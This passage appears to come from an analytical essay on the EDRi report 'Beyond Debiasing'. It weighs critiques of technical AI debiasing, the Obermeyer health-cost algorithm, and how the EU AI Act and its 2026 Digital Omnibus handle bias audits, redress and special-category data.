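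The organisational view concerns the institutions that buy these services. During the COVID-19 pandemic, universities came to depend on outside companies for remote teaching and administration. Balayn and Gürses argue that such universities stop investing in their own systems and replace their technical staff with people who manage licences. Once that expertise is gone, switching back is hard. A hospital or school in this position may be unable to change an AI service that treats some of its patients or pupils badly.

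The four views differ in how much they have to do with discrimination. The label "orphan" is a bad idea whoever is in the picture. A company that underpays all its data labellers equally is exploiting them rather than discriminating between them, although Balayn and Gürses point out that gig workers are disproportionately migrants and members of racialised groups. The university example is mostly about cloud software and would worry the same people if AI did not exist. Balayn and Gürses present the views as sketches and say that researchers have barely studied how AI is produced. The views establish that a fair score leaves many questions about a system unanswered, but they give less reason to address those questions through discrimination law rather than labour, competition or environmental law.

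### The health algorithm that predicted costs

Balayn and Gürses distinguish debiasing a model from rethinking what it is for, but a 2019 study shows that the two can be hard to tell apart. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for an extra-care programme. The software gave each patient a risk score based on predicted health costs. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

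The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the cost predictions understated how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer's team worked with the developer on a new version that predicted a combination of health and cost. They measured bias as the number of extra chronic conditions Black patients had compared with white patients who had the same score, and the new version reduced it by 84%.

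This was debiasing by the usual definition, since the developer changed the labels in the training data and the team judged the result by a disparity between groups. Yet Balayn and Gürses list poor proxy data, such as costs standing in for health, among the problems that debiasing methods do not address. They have a point, because a developer who checked only whether the cost predictions were equally accurate across groups would have found almost nothing to fix. To find the problem, someone first had to ask what the hospitals wanted the score for.

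Measuring a disparity led the team to question the model's purpose, and the remedy was a technical change. The example suggests that technical work and rethinking a model's purpose need not be rivals. Its success was limited, however, because the new version could direct more help to Black patients but did not address why the health system had spent less on them.

### The case for measuring

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Rediet Abebe and other fairness researchers give a broader reply to this kind of criticism. They accept that much technical work takes an unjust status quo for granted, but argue that computing can still help people who want fundamental change, in four ways. Researchers can measure a social problem precisely. They can make institutions spell out their goals, because a computer needs explicit instructions. They can show that a technical fix will not work.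 And they can use public interest in algorithms to draw attention to an old injustice.

In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica's figures made a long-standing complaint about US courts hard to ignore, and the mathematics showed that no adjustment to the tool would satisfy everyone. Chouldechova nevertheless warned against abandoning data-driven tools "on the basis of negative headlines", because such tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgement. She also wanted developers to show that their tools were free of measurable biases in the setting where courts would use them.

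Many people in the field now accept much of the criticism. Alvarez, Bringas-Colmenarejo and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Advice and Best Practices on Bias and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence*, cite the EDRi report and object to a "hyper-fixation on data" as the source of bias. They want developers and regulators to examine the whole process of making a system, including the exploitation of the workers who label the data. They also reject the idea that labels can record a neutral truth in an unequal society.

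Technical methods now address some harms that once seemed outside their scope. Balayn and Gürses use navigation apps as an example of harm outside the fairness frame, because an app can treat all its drivers equally and still fill a quiet neighbourhood with traffic. Ferrara treats the effect of route recommendations on places as a fairness problem and proposes ways to reduce it. However, Ferrara uses "structural" to describe networks, rankings and other relations between people or places. Critics of debiasing usually use the word to refer to laws, institutions and historical injustice, which technical methods still mostly cannot address.

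### Does debiasing divert attention from reform?

Balayn and Gürses claim that regulators who rely on debiasing turn attention away from the wider inequalities that AI causes. If so, measuring bias could do harm even when it is done well.

The most convincing example in "Beyond Debiasing" is social media. A platform that uses machine learning to maximise engagement may push hate speech up the feed and minorities' posts down. When critics complain, the company can treat the problem as one of which posts to remove, then debias those decisions so that error rates are equal across groups of users. The platform still pursues engagement, which caused the problem. This is a plausible account of how debiasing could divert attention from the business model, but "Beyond Debiasing" does not show that a particular company would have changed its business model if debiasing had not been available.

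Balayn and Gürses's other main example is facial recognition in the United States. They complain that the moratorium there was based on biased and wrongful arrests and, apart from privacy concerns, not on objections to automatic facial recognition itself. But a moratorium goes much further than debiasing a system, because it stops people from using it. The evidence of bias seems to have helped the campaigners, even if they won on narrower grounds than Balayn and Gürses would have liked.

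Better evidence would come from comparing similar governments or companies that had and had not adopted debiasing, to see which went on to ban harmful systems, change their policies or consult the people affected. Balayn and Gürses offer no such comparison. Single cases are hard to interpret. Amsterdam, for example, stopped its welfare model after measuring bias in it, but had earlier carried on when its advisory council objected on other grounds.

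## The report's recommendations and the EU AI Act

Balayn and Gürses close with six recommendations, which they divide into 24 more specific ones. None would ban debiasing. In the first, they advise policymakers who continue to rely on technical methods to define the problem, explain the limits of debiasing and support interdisciplinary research. Its firmest demand is that anyone who tests a system for discrimination should also assess the system's purpose.

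The second recommendation would reduce providers' discretion. Independent auditors would have access to data and production systems, and a system that failed its audit could be corrected, restricted or banned. A bias audit would check for obvious problems before a fuller investigation. Balayn and Gürses also want "hard limits" on access to sensitive data, and they warn against putting minorities under more surveillance in the name of debiasing.

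The third recommendation extends regulation to labour conditions, environmental damage and harm to people the system never assessed. Audits would cover the whole supply chain and each setting where customers use a service. For example, hundreds of government agencies use Amazon's Rekognition image analysis service, so a single test by Amazon could miss problems that arise at only some of them. The recommendation also includes a ban on systems based on racist or pseudoscientific ideas, such as the idea that a photograph reveals whether someone is a criminal.

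The fourth recommendation would let people affected by a system contest it, obtain redress and trigger an audit. The fifth asks policymakers to consider large technology companies' control of computational infrastructure when they fund or regulate AI. The sixth would hold a school or hospital that buys an AI service accountable for discriminatory results, but would also give it rights against the supplier.

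Some of these demands are much easier to test than others. A regulator can check whether an auditor has access to a model, but it is hard to say when policymakers have learned enough from earlier work on inequality. Balayn and Gürses also don't say where the hard limits on sensitive data should lie, although they had criticised the EU's own documents for this kind of vagueness.

### The 2021 proposal

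The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI Act was the only draft law among the six policy documents. Balayn and Gürses include it in their tables of harms and causes but give it no row in their table of remedies, although they list it in the notes below that table.

The omission matters because the proposal covered much more than data quality. It would have banned four practices: subliminal manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerability due to age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and (with exceptions) live biometric identification by police in public places. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or welfare, would have had to manage risks, keep records and ensure human oversight, as well as check their data. Chander therefore overstates the case in the foreword by claiming that the whole policy conversation centred on debiasing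 "to the general exclusion of other governance solutions".

However, the proposal supports the argument about power. It set no fairness metric and let most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. It also gave rejected job applicants no right to complain or receive an explanation.

### What the law now provides

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689. In July 2026 it amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law intended to make compliance easier. The table compares the amended Act with the main demands from 2021.

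| Demand | AI Act as amended in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful systems | Nine prohibited practices (Article 5) | Partly met |
| Less discretion for providers | Providers can judge some systems not to be high-risk (6(3)), choose how to measure bias (10) and usually assess themselves (43) | Mostly ignored |
| Independent audits | Outside assessment of some systems, and tests at the request of equality bodies (43, 77) | Partly met |
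| Checks in each setting of use | Fundamental rights impact assessments by some deployers (27) | Partly met |
| Contestation and redress | Complaints and explanations (85, 86) | Partly met |
| Hard limits on sensitive data | Six conditions, but for many more users than in 2024 (4a) | Partly met |
| Audits along the supply chain | Duties to share information and technical access (25) | Slightly met |
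| Limits on infrastructure power | None | Ignored |

The Act's bans go further than those in the 2021 proposal. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, eight of which have been illegal since February 2025. One ban covers using biometric data, such as face images, to infer a person's race or sexual orientation, but its list of characteristics does not include gender, and it has an exception for law enforcement. Another forbids using only a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, but it generally does not cover software that directs police to particular neighbourhoods.

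The ninth ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A "nudification" app would be just as unacceptable if it worked equally well on everyone, so no fairness metric would have revealed the problem. Lawmakers banned these apps in the same law that made it easier to collect data for debiasing, which is some evidence against the claim that attention to debiasing crowds out stronger measures.

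Providers nevertheless keep most of their discretion. The Act lists uses that are normally high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, welfare and policing. Unless its system profiles people, a provider can decide under Article 6(3) that the system is an exception, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus removed the summary of the provider's reasons from the public entry, although national authorities can still request the full assessment.

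Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases that are likely to cause unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and to take appropriate measures against them. It sets no metric or threshold. Technical standards might supply these, but they are late, and Balayn and Gürses had objected to leaving such questions to standards bodies. Under Article 43, the provider of a recruitment or credit system assesses its own compliance. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

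This is close to what the argument about power predicts, but a court can still find discrimination after a provider has assessed its own system favourably, and national regulators can investigate the system. Article 77 lets equality bodies obtain documentation through those regulators and ask for a technical test if the documents are insufficient. This test is the closest the Act comes to the independent audits Balayn and Gürses wanted, but a person who suspects discrimination has no right to demand one.

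Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system, to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must identify who the system might harm and plan human oversight and a way to handle complaints. The assessment therefore covers more than the model, but most private employers are exempt, and the Act does not require deployers to consult the people affected.

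Article 85 lets anyone complain to a regulator about a breach of the Act. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a listed high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. If a bank refuses someone a loan on the basis of an AI credit score, the bank must explain the score's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to a new decision or compensation, which they would have to seek under discrimination or data protection law.

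The Omnibus postponed many of these protections. The main duties for listed uses such as recruitment and credit were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. A company that puts a recruitment tool on the market before December 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Older systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

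Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay from the opposite side, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has given itself more time instead of fixing this.

The Act does less to address supply chains and infrastructure. Suppliers must give the provider of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs to comply. If one company turns another's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known limitations and allow testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. These duties could expose problems that a single test would miss, but they do not require an independent audit of the supply chain.

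The Omnibus also strengthened the European Commission's AI Office, which can now inspect companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models. But the office enforces the AI Act, which does not limit how much a school or hospital may depend on one supplier. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 separately regulates the market power of some of the largest platforms. The AI Act also does little about the harms of producing AI, such as data labellers' poor working conditions, and its environmental rules go little further than documenting the energy that general-purpose models use.

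### The dilemma over sensitive data

Measuring disparities between groups defined by characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation means processing special-category data, which EU data protection law prohibits unless an exception applies.

Asking people to volunteer the information may not solve the problem. Suppose a recruitment tool selects 320 of 800 white applicants (40%) and 60 of 200 Black applicants (30%), so the disparate impact ratio is 0.75. All the white applicants state their ethnic origin, but only 50 of the Black applicants do, perhaps because the others fear discrimination. If the tool selected 20 of those 50 (40%), the measured ratio would be 1. Balayn and Gürses give a similar example, in which overweight people do not tell an insurer their weight.

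Proxies can mislead too. Auditors of image systems often use skin colour in place of race, but the two do not correspond exactly. Artificial data avoid some of these difficulties. An auditor can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in whether the name is associated with a particular ethnic group, without using anyone's personal data. However, this test would not detect a tool that disadvantages Black applicants because of where they live.

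Collecting real data on ethnicity is especially contentious in Europe, partly because of the Holocaust. Balayn and Gürses quote a 2017 study by Lilla Farkas for the European Commission, which found that campaigners disagreed about it. Long-established anti-racist organisations and Jewish and Roma communities generally opposed collecting such data. Groups that campaigned against hate crime or represented unrecognised communities were more likely to support it.

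Activists who want to prove discrimination have asked police forces to keep statistics by ethnicity. Balayn and Gürses argue that this demand does not justify building administrative AI systems around ethnicity. The distinction is sensible, but the same records could serve both purposes, so a lot depends on who holds them and what the law lets that organisation do with them.

Balayn and Gürses also predict that debiasing will probably increase surveillance of the people it is supposed to protect. Their worry is reasonable, since a Google contractor sought out homeless people for face scans, but they do not estimate how common such practices are. Refusing to collect data can also harm people, because they may then be unable to prove the discrimination they suffer.

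### The wider permission of 2026

The 2024 Act addressed this dilemma with a narrow exception. Article 10(5) allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and also covers providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models.

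The old safeguards remain. An organisation may use special-category data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must limit re-use, control access, keep the data from other parties and record why it needed them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Organisations newly allowed to use such data must also be looking for biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

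The European Parliament and Council justify the change by pointing out that deployers can also cause bias, and that bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk category. Their example is software that scores applications for public permits or licences, where bias could exclude some groups from public services. Balayn and Gürses's recommendations lend this argument some support, because a local authority can hardly audit a system in the setting where it is used if only the provider may process the necessary data.

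The objection is that many more organisations can now hold records of people's ethnicity or health, and that they are the first to judge whether this is strictly necessary. Article 4a also does not require these new users to look for bias, so people may lose some privacy without gaining any protection from discrimination.

The timing strengthens this objection. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Organisations can use the permission in Article 4a now, because it belongs to a chapter of the Act that already applies, while providers' duty to check high-risk systems for bias begins in December 2027 at the earliest. Lawmakers reasonably wanted to give providers a legal basis for preparing, but that does not explain why other organisations should have the permission without the duty.

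Two of the safeguards also make outside scrutiny harder. Keeping the data from other parties protects the people it describes, but seems to prevent an organisation from sharing it with an independent auditor. Regulators have their own powers to examine datasets, but journalists and civil society groups do not. Deleting the data reduces the risk of misuse, but makes it harder to check later for new disparities like those in Amsterdam's live pilot.

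Balayn and Gürses want independent audits, continuous monitoring and strict limits on sensitive data, but they don't say which should take priority when these conflict. A public body could hold the data and run tests for outside auditors, although people would then have to trust that body with a large collection of sensitive records.

### Evidence of influence

There is better evidence that lawmakers and campaigners agreed with Balayn and Gürses than that they acted on *Beyond Debiasing*. The report's clearest documented uses are in journalism and research. Computer Weekly reported on it, and Alvarez and colleagues cited it in their 2024 policy advice. Neither the 2024 Act nor the 2026 Omnibus cites the report, but EU laws rarely cite outside research, so this is only weak evidence that it had no influence. A parliamentary amendment that cited the report in its justification would be much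 stronger evidence of influence.

In November 2021, two months after the report came out, EDRi and more than 100 other organisations published a joint statement calling for the proposed AI Act to include more bans, impact assessments by deployers, and rights to complain and obtain redress. Parliament included a fundamental rights impact assessment in its 2023 negotiating position, and the final Act contains at least a limited version of each demand. The campaign may well have contributed to these provisions, but that does not show that *Beyond Debiasing* did.

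EDRi had also begun campaigning before Balayn and Gürses published their report. Its foreword mentions EDRi's 2020 recommendations on AI regulation and an earlier call by civil society groups for "red lines", meaning bans on uses that violate fundamental rights. EDRi would probably have pursued those bans without the report. Balayn and Gürses specifically criticised the 2021 proposal's treatment of sensitive data, but lawmakers kept the permission to use such data and later extended it to many more organisations.
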